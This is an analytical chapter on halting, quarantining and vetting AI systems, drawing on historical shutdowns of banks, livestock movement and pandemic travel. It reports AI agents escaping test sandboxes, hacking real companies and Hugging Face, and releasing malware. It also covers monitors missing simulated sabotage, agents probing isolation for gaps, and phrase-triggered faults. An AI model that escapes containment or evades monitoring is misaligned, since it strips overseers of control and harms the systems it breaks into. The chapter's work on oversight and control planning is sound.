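### Gaps in coverage

Private copies of open-weight models are the largest gap in a halt, although how much they matter depends on the danger. Suppose that three developers do 95% of a country's AI work in their data centres, and 200,000 private machines do the rest. Switching off the three developers would stop 95% of the work but leave the 200,000 private machines running. That is excellent coverage if the danger is a fault in a popular model, but if the danger is a criminal with a private copy, the halt achieves almost nothing, except perhaps to make the criminal's activity easier to notice.

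Data centres abroad are another gap in a national halt. An American order can cover an American company's foreign servers, and the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied worldwide. But an American order can't stop a Chinese company's servers in China. In 2001 Canada closed its airspace within an hour of the United States because Canadian officials feared the same attackers, but a rival government that didn't feel threatened might prefer to keep its systems running while its competitor stopped.

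Some processes continue after the model has stopped. An agent may have scheduled a bank transfer, started a program on a rented server or emailed instructions to a contractor who doesn't know that an AI wrote them. Staff have to go through the agent's records and cancel whatever they can, starting with anything that moves money or controls machinery. If the agent kept poor records, staff may never find everything.

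### Last resorts

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what options might remain if these ordinary measures failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread or will spread around the world, and that it threatens the survival of the US government or of humanity. The paper considers three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and alone.

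The most violent way to stop everything at once is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how well it would work. The walls of a large data centre might protect the computers inside, while the power grid that hospitals and waterworks depend on could fail. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

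The second option is to shut down the internet, which was built to survive the loss of its parts and has no central switch. The US government would need control of the big network companies, most of which are probably foreign, or of the twelve organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory. Nine of those organisations are American, but stored copies of the directory would keep many addresses working for about a day. Engineers could also disconnect major cables and exchanges, though Vermeer thinks this would only slow traffic. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and factories would lose their connections. If the shutdown did contain the AI, people would still have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to coordinate.

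The third option is to release other AI programs, either to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to find and delete it. This would do the least damage if it worked. But such programs are speculative, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. The pulse and the internet shutdown cause so much collateral damage because they attack things that both the AI and people depend on. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better wherever the targets are known. His study therefore supports stopping a dangerous system early, while it is still in a few known buildings.

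### The companies' brakes

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the emergency brakes that the leading developers had built for their own systems by September 2026. At OpenAI, a monitoring model reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI wants severe cases eventually to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

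The company says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That is easy to claim afterwards, and an early alert is not enough if the automatic switch fails, as it did on 20 September.

A halt is of little use if nobody knows when to call it, and Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitoring notices sabotage at all. The company ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. These figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the monitoring may have improved since.

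Salesforce, which sells business software, offers its customers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the passwords and keys that the agent needs. A customer can therefore stop one misbehaving agent without halting the rest of its business. But each of these switches works only on systems that its owner controls, so, as Axios notes, no single switch can stop everything.

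### Keeping essential services running

Before a halt, every hospital, bank and utility needs a list of the tasks it uses AI for. AI inside products bought from other companies is difficult to find. A hospital may never have signed a contract with OpenAI, but its appointment software may send every request to an OpenAI model. Many organisations found out how much they depended on one supplier only when a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled their computers in July 2024.

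For each task on the list, managers should estimate how long it can stop before somebody gets hurt. Marketing copy can wait for weeks and hospital discharge letters for a day or so, but checks on drug doses can hardly wait at all. Tasks that can't wait need a fallback, and only those without a workable fallback need an exemption from the halt.

Under a proposal called *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI providers to prepare such substitutes in advance, much as hospitals must have backup generators. If a model became dangerous, the provider would switch it off and send its essential work to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to ordinary software. Customers would already have tested the changeover.

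Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital uses a frontier model to check 2,000 prescriptions a day. The model flags 2% of them as possibly dangerous, and a pharmacist spends six minutes on each of the 40, or four hours a day. When the halt begins, the hospital switches to an older, less accurate model that flags 10%. Reviewing those 200 prescriptions takes 20 hours, so the hospital needs two more pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. Without any model, pharmacists would have to check all 2,000. At two minutes each, that would take 67 hours, or more than eight shifts.

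So the fallback is both an older model and two pharmacists who have agreed to come in at short notice. The older model may also miss some errors that the newer one would catch. The hospital can measure this in advance by comparing both models' results on last month's prescriptions.

The substitute has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. An older model in the same data centre is no help if officials cut the power to the building, and one from the same developer may have the same fault. The substitute also has to be still available, and developers regularly retire old models because they cost money to maintain. Last year's system may not be good enough to defend against hackers with a frontier model, and a bank might need an exemption from the halt instead.

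### What exemptions cost

Every exemption is leakage that officials have chosen to allow. The decision rule from earlier gives a rough estimate of its cost. In that example, a halt would prevent 40% of a $500 billion loss and cause $6 billion of harm itself. Suppose exempting hospitals and other essential users would reduce this harm to $2 billion, saving $4 billion. If the probability of the attack is 20%, each percentage point of the loss that the halt prevents is worth 0.2 × 0.01 × $500 billion, or $1 billion. The exemptions are therefore worthwhile if the halt still prevents more than 36% of the loss.

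If the probability is 50%, each point is worth $2.5 billion, and the exemptions should take away no more than 1.6 points. Officials should therefore grant fewer exemptions when they are more certain of the danger. They may do the opposite, because every industry has a reason to call itself essential in a frightening emergency.

The radar codes of 2001 suggest a way to limit the misuse of exemptions. The command centre cleared individual flights for stated purposes, so an air ambulance company couldn't use its exemption to carry tourists. An AI exemption could likewise name the system, the task, the tools it may use and the date on which permission ends. A hospital could then keep using a model that reads X-rays while its billing agents stayed shut down. Somebody should also watch exempt systems more closely than usual, since attackers would have good reason to try to use them.

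### Drills

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, compares these shutdowns to the test messages that keep the hotline between Washington and Moscow working.

Aviation offers a closer precedent. In 1960, 1961 and 1962, the United States and Canada grounded civil aircraft for up to 12 hours at a time so that their air forces could practise against mock Soviet bombers. Airlines had months to prepare for these exercises, called Sky Shield, but they showed that civil air traffic across both countries could be stopped and restarted.

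Five minutes would be cheap. If a halt costs $2 billion a day, as in the earlier example, five minutes cost about $7 million, plus whatever goes wrong during the restart. A drill has failed if any of the following happens:

- A company doesn't confirm that it has received the order.
- A service still answers questions after the deadline.
- Agents go on changing files or sending messages, which the websites they use can see in their own records.
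- A hospital's fallback doesn't start, or nobody on duty knows how to start it.
- A service doesn't come back when the drill ends.

Even a perfect result would leave a lot untested. The test wouldn't cover private copies of open-weight models, and a service that has stopped answering may still be running inside the company, so inspectors would need separate proof that its systems were off. Companies would also prepare if they knew the date, so regulators could announce the week but not the hour. Hospitals could still avoid scheduling risky work that week unless they had extra staff.

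Governments can use role-playing exercises to test whether officials would order a halt in time, which a technical drill doesn't test. *Infinite Potential* describes one that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times at RAND. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to recommend a response. The exercise didn't shut down any real computers. A government could combine such an exercise with a technical drill by starting with a simulated warning and measuring the time until the last service shuts down.

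The main weakness of a five-minute drill is that almost any organisation can get through it by waiting. The hospital in the example would not need its two extra pharmacists. It could find out whether they would come, without waiting for a national drill, by running on its fallback for a whole day with the frontier model ready in case of trouble.

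## Quarantine: how long to isolate, and how completely

Once the units have stopped, someone has to decide how long and how strictly to isolate them. Doctors and port officials have faced both questions for more than six centuries, but their answers are much better suited to plague than to AI.

### From thirty days to forty

Ragusa depended on trade, so it could not turn away everyone who came from a place with plague. Under its decree of July 1377, these travellers had to spend a month in the nearby town of Cavtat or on the islet of Mrkan. Anyone from Ragusa who visited them or brought them food without permission had to stay for a month as well. Without this rule, visitors could have carried the disease back to the city.

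Other Mediterranean ports copied the idea, and in the fifteenth century the usual wait grew to forty days. Quarantine takes its name from *quaranta*, the Italian for forty. Nobody had measured plague's incubation period, and the number may have come from Lent or from an old medical teaching that the symptoms of an acute illness appear within forty days. Plague symptoms usually appear within about a week of infection, so either wait was long enough for travellers. Cargo was harder to make safe because it could contain rats and fleas, and Ragusa had further outbreaks after 1377.

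### What remains after the wait

Suppose that *N* infected people go into isolation for *T* days, and that *F*(*T*) is the share who have shown symptoms by then. The number who leave with a hidden infection is

*N* × (1 − *F*(*T*))

Lauer, Grantz and colleagues (2020), in *The Incubation Period of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, estimated *F*(*T*) from 181 patients whose infection and first symptoms they could roughly date. Half of the people who developed symptoms did so within 5.1 days, and 97.5% within 11.5 days. By day 14 the share was about 99%, so 101 of every 10,000 infected people would fall ill after release. The last column of the table gives a pessimistic estimate, which the true number had only about a 1% chance of exceeding.

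| Length of isolation | Fall ill after release, per 10,000 infected | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2,121 | 3,649 |
| 14 days | 101 | 482 |
| 21 days | 9.5 | 83 |
| 28 days | 1.4 | 18 |

Each extra week of quarantine confines about as many people as the one before but catches far fewer cases. Suppose that 10,000 people are in quarantine and one in 100 is infected. The second week catches about 20 cases, or one for every 500 weeks of confinement. The third week catches about one case, a rate of one for every 11,000 weeks of confinement. Two weeks is therefore a sensible limit for most people, although Lauer and colleagues thought a longer period might be prudent after an unusually risky exposure, such as nursing a patient without protective equipment.

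How long to isolate people depends heavily on the few who take longest to develop symptoms, and small studies provide the least information about them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of incubation period and serial interval of COVID-19*, found almost the same median, 5.4 days, but it took until day 15 for 97.5% of their patients to develop symptoms. On that estimate, a 14-day quarantine would miss more than 250 in 10,000 cases instead of 101. In one of the studies reviewed in *The incubation period during the pandemic of COVID-19*, it took about 16 days for 95% to fall ill, so the same quarantine would miss more than 500.

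The formula also leaves out people who never develop symptoms. Quarantine still works for most of them, because they recover and stop being infectious before it ends. But they can infect others first, and then the wait has to start again. In February 2020 Japan quarantined the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* for two weeks. Passengers mostly stayed in their cabins, while the crew continued to cook, serve meals and share quarters. More than 700 of the roughly 3,700 people on board eventually tested positive. Many had caught the virus before the quarantine started, but fourteen days from the start was too short for anyone who caught it in the second week.

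### Why a leaky barrier buys little time

A barrier that stops most contacts sounds nearly as good as one that stops them all. Suppose that a danger is growing in one place and doubles every *d* days, and that officials cut a share *q* of the contacts between that place and everywhere else. If they cut 90%, a tenth as many infected people get out. But once the outbreak at the source has grown tenfold, as many get out as before. The barrier therefore delays the danger's arrival by about

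*d* × log₂(1/(1 − *q*))

days, where the logarithm counts how many doublings it takes to make up for the cut.

| Contacts cut | Delay if the danger doubles every day | Every 3 days | Every 4.2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |
| 90% | 3 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| 99% | 7 days | 20 days | 28 days |
| 99.9% | 10 days | 30 days | 42 days |

Cutting 99% of contacts instead of 90% adds only as much delay as cutting the first 90% did, although the last few contacts are usually the hardest to cut. The formula assumes that the outbreak keeps growing at the same rate, that the barrier goes up all at once and stays up, and that the danger has not yet escaped. The delay is longer if growth at the source slows, and may be much shorter if the danger is already outside.

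The last assumption failed in Wuhan. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, simulated the pandemic across more than 3,200 areas of the world, linked by data on flights and ground travel. They estimated that infections doubled every 4.2 days. China closed Wuhan to travel on 23 January 2020, which in the model delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days. About 7,500 people elsewhere in mainland China had the virus by the day before the ban, and infections there kept doubling without new cases from Wuhan. Tian and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, likewise concluded that the ban came too late to keep the virus out of 262 other cities. They gave more credit to closing public transport and entertainment venues and banning gatherings.

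The Wuhan ban did more for other countries at first. The simulated number of cases reaching them from mainland China fell by 77%, which by the formula equals a delay of about nine days. Within two to three weeks the number was rising again, because travellers were bringing the virus from Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

Chinazzi and colleagues also modelled wider cuts, to all travel in and out of mainland China. With 40% less travel, the rest of the world would detect 170 imported cases a day by 1 March, and with 90% less it would detect 35. If cases double every 4.2 days, they take a little under ten days to grow from 35 a day to 170. The formula predicts a difference of 11 days between the two cuts. The two figures are close, but their agreement isn't independent evidence, since the model and the formula both start from exponential growth.

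A 40% cut in travel combined with a 25% cut in transmission left only 26 imported cases a day, fewer than the 90% travel cut alone. Early detection and isolation of the sick slow the outbreak's growth, which increases *d* and so lengthens the delay that any barrier provides.

A quarantine can also be less complete than it looks. *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, in which a 99% cut in air travel from infected regions delayed the peak by up to two weeks. People could still arrive by land, and restricting that route too increased the delay to about three and a half weeks. The restrictions reduced the size of the epidemic by at most 10%.

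### American cities in 1918

Somebody has to use the time that a delay provides. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in 2007 that the main benefit was time to develop a vaccine and that "Anything else is just delay" (CIDRAP News, *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic*, 2007). He had been studying American cities in the influenza pandemic of 1918, when no effective vaccine was on the way. The cities closed schools, churches and theatres, banned gatherings and isolated patients, but they started at different points in their epidemics and stopped at different times. Three teams used these differences to estimate how well the measures worked.

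In *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) compared when 17 cities had introduced 19 kinds of measure. In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities to estimate how many people would have died without the measures.

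The largest of the three studies covered 43 cities over 24 weeks, during which influenza and pneumonia killed about 115,000 more people than usual. For each city, Markel, Lipman and colleagues, in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, counted the days from when the death rate passed twice its normal level to the first major measure. Cities that acted sooner tended to have later and lower peaks and fewer total deaths. Response time was strongly linked to the timing of the peak, with a rank correlation of −0.74, where −1 would mean that the two rankings of cities were exact opposites. Its links with the height of the peak (0.31) and total deaths (0.37) were much weaker.

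In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, the economist Barro (2020) later reanalysed the data from the 43 cities and found a smaller benefit.

| Study | Effect on the peak | Effect on total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchett and colleagues | About 50% lower in cities that acted early | About 20% lower, with weaker statistical support |
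| Bootsma and Ferguson | Transmission down by up to 30–50% in the four best cities | Perhaps 10–30% lower |
| Markel and colleagues | 46% lower in the typical early city than in the typical late one | 22% lower |
| Barro | Much lower relative to average deaths | Small and not statistically significant |

The percentages for Markel's team come from a comparison of medians, with no adjustment for other differences between the cities. With their full statistical model, the team could test whether the measures mattered but not estimate how much.

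All four studies found a clearer effect on peak deaths than on total deaths. Philadelphia and St Louis are the usual example. Philadelphia lost about 250 people per 100,000 to the epidemic in its worst week, while St Louis lost 30 in its own worst week, about an eighth as many. Over the whole 24 weeks, Philadelphia lost 748 per 100,000 and St Louis lost 358, about half as many.

The main reason is that closures protect people without making them immune. Few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks, and the most common combination, closed schools with a ban on gatherings, typically lasted four. When a successful city reopened, many people there could still catch the virus. At least 18 of the 43 cities had a second peak. Denver closed, reopened, had a second wave and closed again, and it ended with 631 deaths per 100,000, more than most of the cities. Markel's team found no city whose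 second peak came while its first set of measures was still in force. This is some of their best evidence that the measures worked, because it compares each city with itself.

Comparisons between cities are easier to challenge. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, the historian Barry (2007) checked two of the 43 cities and thought Markel's team had got both wrong. The team had listed New York as the first city to act because of its quarantine. Barry found no trace of a quarantine in the health department's records, which were detailed enough to count washed laboratory flasks. The claim came from the city's health commissioner, who Barry thinks was lying to the newspapers. In Chicago, Barry found that the first substantial closures came when deaths were already at their peak, 21 days after the date the team had used. The team defended its account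 of New York with newspaper reports from the time. Barry accepts that these errors don't prove the measures useless, but he suspects that correcting them might make the results statistically insignificant. Immunity from a mild wave of influenza that spring may instead have protected some people in both cities.

Bootsma and Ferguson found that cities with high death rates in 1917 also tended to do badly in 1918, so some of the difference between cities existed before the pandemic. Their model also suggests that people avoided one another voluntarily when many were dying. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, objected that nobody knows how far people obeyed the orders. Hatchett replied that this matters less than knowing that a city's policies can reduce transmission. But it matters to someone who wants to copy the policy, because an order might work only where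 people are already frightened. The virus also reached Boston and other eastern cities first, which gave cities further west some warning, so a city that responded quickly may just have been lucky in when the virus arrived.

Together, the studies are good evidence that early closures lowered the peak, but only modest evidence that they saved many lives overall. A lower peak still helps when hospitals, or repair crews, can handle only so much at once.

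A few places did much better by shutting themselves off almost completely. An earlier study by Markel looked at seven communities, including a naval station, a college and a school for the blind, that had almost no illness and no deaths in the autumn wave. They strictly controlled who came in and out. But Markel chose them because they had escaped, so the study doesn't show how many other communities tried the same thing and failed.

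### The livestock ban of 2001

Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic shows how much can be lost in the first days of a halt. Foot-and-mouth is a viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs that spreads very easily and often causes only slight symptoms in sheep. Vets found it in pigs at an abattoir in Essex on 19 February 2001, and laboratory tests confirmed it the next day. They traced it to a pig farm in Northumberland, where it had probably been present for weeks. It had spread from there to nearby sheep, and dealers had taken infected sheep through busy markets to farms across the country. At least 57 farms had the disease by the time anyone knew it was in Britain.

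The government banned the movement of livestock nationwide on 23 February, three days after the confirmation. In those three days farmers and dealers kept moving and selling sheep, including at Longtown in Cumbria, the county later hit hardest. Epidemiologists later estimated that a ban a few days earlier would have greatly reduced the size of the epidemic, perhaps by as much as half.

The ban largely stopped the disease from jumping between distant regions, but the virus still spread from infected farms to their neighbours, on people and vehicles as well as through the air. In late March the government therefore ordered the slaughter of animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on adjoining farms within 48. Many vets and farmers thought much of the slaughter on adjoining farms was unnecessary, and scientists still disagree about how much it helped, since new cases were already close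 to their peak when it began.

The last case came on 30 September, after more than 2,000 farms had been infected. Over six million animals died, about a third of them for reasons other than disease control. The ban had trapped many of these in fields without enough grass or in overcrowded sheds, and the government paid farmers to have them killed. The epidemic cost the public sector about £3 billion and private businesses about £5 billion. Much of the private loss was in tourism, because the authorities had also closed footpaths and discouraged visits to the countryside.

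The official inquiry, led by the businessman Iain Anderson, reported in July 2002. It found that the government had been unprepared for an outbreak on this scale and had reacted too slowly, and it called for a national movement ban as soon as a first case was confirmed. When foot-and-mouth escaped from a laboratory site in Surrey in August 2007, the government imposed the ban the day the first case was confirmed, and only eight farms were infected. Comparing the two outbreaks somewhat overstates the benefit of the new policy, because in 2007 the virus had not already spread through the sheep markets.

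### Why waiting doesn't clear a model

Quarantine works only if *F*(*T*) rises towards 100% during the wait. It does for animals, because they fall ill or recover, but not for a copy of an AI model on a disk, which is as dangerous after two years as on the first day.

A fault planted in software needn't show itself either. The Michelangelo virus, discovered in 1991, did nothing noticeable on an infected computer until 6 March, when it overwrote data on the hard disk. An owner who isolated the computer on 7 March and watched it for eleven months would have seen nothing wrong. Leaving it switched off on 6 March would have saved the data, but the virus would still have been there the following year. Michelangelo's trigger was at least a date, which a long enough quarantine would reach. A fault in an AI model might respond to a particular phrase, and if nobody types that phrase during the quarantine,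 *F*(*T*) stays at zero however long the quarantine lasts.

Waiting is more useful against agents that are already running. An agent on a rented server stops when the rental ends, and a stolen password stops working when it expires, unless someone renews the rental or the password. Companies could issue only passwords and keys that last for a day, so that a day's isolation would make any stolen ones useless. That day is probably the closest equivalent AI will have to a disease's incubation period. This measure would not affect access that the agents had obtained from other companies.

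Computer networks also face the risk that the 1918 cities faced. If engineers disconnect a network to stop an attack and reconnect it two weeks later without repairing the machines, they will be as vulnerable as before, and a second wave is likely.

Partial isolation looks even weaker for AI than for disease. If agents doubled every two hours by copying themselves to new machines, cutting 99% of their connections would delay them by about 13 hours. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the danger spreads more or less by chance through the remaining contacts. Unlike a virus, an agent can look for gaps, and the OpenAI agent that got online on 20 September found one.

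### Keeping models offline by default

In October 2026 more than 200 researchers published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls on organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattack to "initially default to airgapping", or disconnecting the models from the internet. Within days the letter had 499 signatories, according to Infocom, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also want an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. They want companies to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports.

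The letter followed a series of escapes during tests, some of which involved no clever hacking of the test environment. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies after a partner mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar error with its model Muse Spark. Such cases were rare, but in one of Anthropic's, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 systems before it was removed. An airgap would have prevented all three, because a wrong setting can't connect a computer that has no physical link to the outside.

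An airgap isn't perfect. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick. Staff at an isolated AI laboratory would have to move data in and out, and each transfer could cause a leak. Some abilities are also hard to test offline, although developers can build imitation websites for a model to practise on. OpenAI accepted such limits when it resumed training without internet access on 1 October.

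The signatories leave open how much they want to disconnect. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that they want models offline during testing, which would affect only developers and evaluators. But the recommendation also names organisations that deploy models, and the letter doesn't define "cyber-capable". By late 2026 most frontier models could find and exploit flaws in software. If the default applied to all of them in everyday use, customers could no longer reach them over the internet, which would be close to a whole-system halt of frontier AI. The signatories also ask for a body to approve safer kinds of access, which suggests that they want something narrower.

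They also don't say how long "initially" should last. Waiting doesn't remove the danger, so the period can't be set as a number of days. A company's model and safeguards would have to meet a standard before the company reconnected them, and the body that is supposed to write that standard doesn't exist yet.

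## Closure: examining every unit before it reopens

If waiting can't show which units are dangerous, somebody has to examine each one. The best-known attempt at this across a whole system was the American bank holiday of March 1933, when officials had about a week to decide which of nearly 17,000 banks could reopen.

### How state closures spread the run

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to save one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. Silber (2009) explains in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the closure set off the panic the governor had hoped to prevent. Depositors in other states took it as proof that banks were unsafe and withdrew their money while they still could. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied that they were planning closures. Maryland closed its banks in the last week of February. By 8 March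 the public held $7.25 billion in currency, about a third more than it had held four weeks earlier.

By 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, though some avoided the word "holiday". Indiana, for example, had just passed a law that let banks limit withdrawals to 0.1%.

A national closure would not have spread the run this way. Dighe points out in *Saving Private Capitalism* that once every bank has shut, a closure in one state can't start a run in the next.

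### The wartime law

Herbert Hoover, the outgoing president, refused to close the banks without Roosevelt's public support. He preferred to restrict only withdrawals of gold and currency. He also doubted that the closure would survive a legal challenge, because its only basis was the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had passed for the First World War.

Roosevelt took office on 4 March and used the law anyway. He issued a proclamation at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. It suspended all banking transactions for four days, except those the Treasury secretary allowed. On 9 March Congress approved the closure retroactively in the Emergency Banking Act. Both houses passed the bill and Roosevelt signed it within nine hours of its introduction. He extended the closure that night.

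The Act also gave officials three ways to deal with weak banks. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises banks with a national charter, could appoint a conservator to run a bank. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government lender, could buy shares in banks that were short of capital. And the Federal Reserve, the central bank, could issue emergency currency backed by ordinary bank assets instead of gold. But the Act contained almost nothing on how to decide which banks should reopen. An executive order left that decision to the Treasury secretary, William Woodin, and a bank he turned down could not appeal.

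### Sorting the banks

On 8 March Francis Awalt, the acting Comptroller, asked the twelve chief national bank examiners to start sorting banks into three classes. Class A banks were sound and could reopen at once. Class B banks were doubtful and needed restrictions or new capital. Class C banks were insolvent and would stay shut unless a conservator could reorganise them.

Federal officials had to judge 5,938 national banks and about 1,000 state-chartered members of the Federal Reserve System. State authorities judged the rest. For a national bank, the chief examiner and Awalt's office made a recommendation, and the regional Federal Reserve Bank had to agree. The Treasury insisted on this because the Reserve Bank would have to lend to the reopened bank if depositors rushed to withdraw their money again. The rule was sensible because it gave the people who approved a bank a reason to care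 whether they were right.

Officials carried out no new examinations before the first reopenings. They relied on reports from the usual twice-yearly inspections and on what they could learn by telephone and telegraph. In Philadelphia, George Norris, head of the regional Reserve Bank, had 800 reports to get through over the weekend. Even without sleep, he would have had less than four minutes for each. Instead, he met the president of a large local bank, and together they listed the banks they thought were sound.

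A bank's class also depended on how much help it could get. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) reports that Awalt at first thought only about 2,500 national banks could meet every demand from depositors. He raised his estimate to about 5,300 after taking into account the emergency lending in the new Act. He also wanted every community to have some banking service, but his map showed that the banks able to reopen without help were too thinly spread. So officials licensed some banks partly because their towns needed a bank.

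In doubtful cases they preferred to reopen. Bank of America had 410 branches and a million depositors. John Calkins, the head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, wanted to keep it shut because of a worrying report from July 1932, but Awalt had a later report that showed it was solvent. Woodin telephoned Calkins and asked whether he would take responsibility for keeping it closed. Calkins said no, and Woodin told him the bank would open.

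### The reopening

On Sunday 12 March Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio to an audience of about 60 million. He promised that only sound banks would reopen, and that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Licensed banks in the twelve Federal Reserve cities opened on Monday 13 March. Those in about 250 other cities with clearing houses, where banks settle payments with one another, opened on Tuesday, and those in smaller places began opening on Wednesday.

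Jaremski and colleagues counted 16,790 commercial banks in business when the holiday began. The table shows what had happened to them by the end of March.

| Status | Banks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reopened | 11,793 | 70% |
| Reopened with restrictions | 1,685 | 10% |
| Still closed | 3,312 | 20% |

Nearly 85% of the full reopenings came in the first week. Restricted banks could usually accept and pay out new deposits but had to ration withdrawals from old ones. In Massachusetts, for example, depositors could at first withdraw only $10, for food, fuel and medicine. About 1,500 more banks received full licences by the end of June, and just under 4,000 either closed for good or needed substantial new capital before they could reopen. A bank that missed the first week could still be viable. Of the 1,417 members of the Federal Reserve System still closed on 16 March, only 303 ended in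 liquidation or receivership, according to Dighe.

On the Monday, depositors queued to put money back. By the end of the month they had returned $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion they had withdrawn since early February. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index rose 15.34% from its last close on 3 March.

Silber checked whether such a rise could easily have happened by chance. That winter, the index's daily changes had a standard deviation of 2.48%. Over the eight trading days from 3 to 15 March, the standard deviation would be 2.48% × √8, or about 7%. The actual rise was twice that, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. But investors had other news to react to, including a bill to cut federal salaries and veterans' benefits.

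### Could anyone have checked them in a week?

If a proper examination takes one person 40 hours, the government would have needed almost 4,000 examiners working ten hours a day for seven days to examine the about 6,900 banks under federal review. It had a few exhausted officials, including Awalt, who usually got home at seven in the morning, took a shower and went back to the Treasury.

The officials knew they were making mistakes. Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, later wrote, "A great many unsound banks were allowed to resume business." In September 1933 he told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented in the room were insolvent. The RFC eventually invested $1.17 billion in 6,105 banks, which means much of the repair came after the banks had reopened.

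Still, Jaremski and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to reopen in March if it was large and had plenty of cash and capital. Their full statistical model, which also includes local politics, the local economy and neighbouring banks, correctly classifies 77% of the decisions. That is a modest improvement on guessing that every bank reopened, which would have been right about 70% of the time. The 77% measures how well the model predicts the decisions, not how many of those decisions were correct. Officials sometimes knew things that weren't on the balance sheet. Harriman National Bank in New York looked large and safe on paper, and every model the researchers tried predicted that it would reopen early. Officials kept it shut, and in 1934 a court convicted its president of fraud.

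### What calmed the depositors

Silber thinks depositors trusted the reopened banks because of a guarantee rather than the rough examination. Under the Emergency Banking Act, a reopened bank could exchange its assets for as much currency as its customers demanded. The Reserve Banks might still have refused to lend against risky assets, so on 11 March Woodin sent the New York Reserve Bank a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. Silber argues that these measures in effect fully insured every deposit in a reopened bank, months before formal deposit insurance began. The *New York Times* reported that some bankers understood the Act as a moral, though not official, guarantee of deposits.

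Silber acknowledges a gap in his explanation. The public didn't know about the telegram, and most Americans didn't read the *New York Times*. He suggests that the administration set out to convince bankers and the press first, and the public through them. This fits the recollections of Raymond Moley, an adviser who helped draft the broadcast.

Silber also doubts that the examination reassured anyone except people who were naive about finance, since a week was far too short to check so many banks. Dighe replies that the public probably *was* naive, and that the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week* apparently were too, since neither questioned the review. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, defend the examiners more strongly. They argue that federal supervisors had identified troubled banks during the earlier crises but had no power to close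 them. When supervisors finally used that power in March 1933, people could believe that the other banks were sound.

Depositors' behaviour after the reopening is some evidence that not everyone believed in a guarantee. If all deposits in reopened banks were equally safe, it shouldn't have mattered when a bank reopened. Roosevelt told listeners in his broadcast that a bank that opened later was in exactly the same position as one that opened on Monday. But Jaremski and colleagues found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted about a decade. Convenience may explain part of the initial shift, since a shopkeeper whose bank stayed shut for three weeks needed another one, but it can hardly explain why equally strong banks were still behind years later.

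This harmed the banks that reopened late but apparently not their local economies. The researchers found no measurable link between how quickly a county's banks reopened and how quickly its retail sales, wholesale trade or manufacturing recovered. Officials who restart a system in stages can therefore worry a little less about stigma. Owners will still fight for an early date. In 1933 banks put so much political pressure on officials that the officials made themselves hard to reach.

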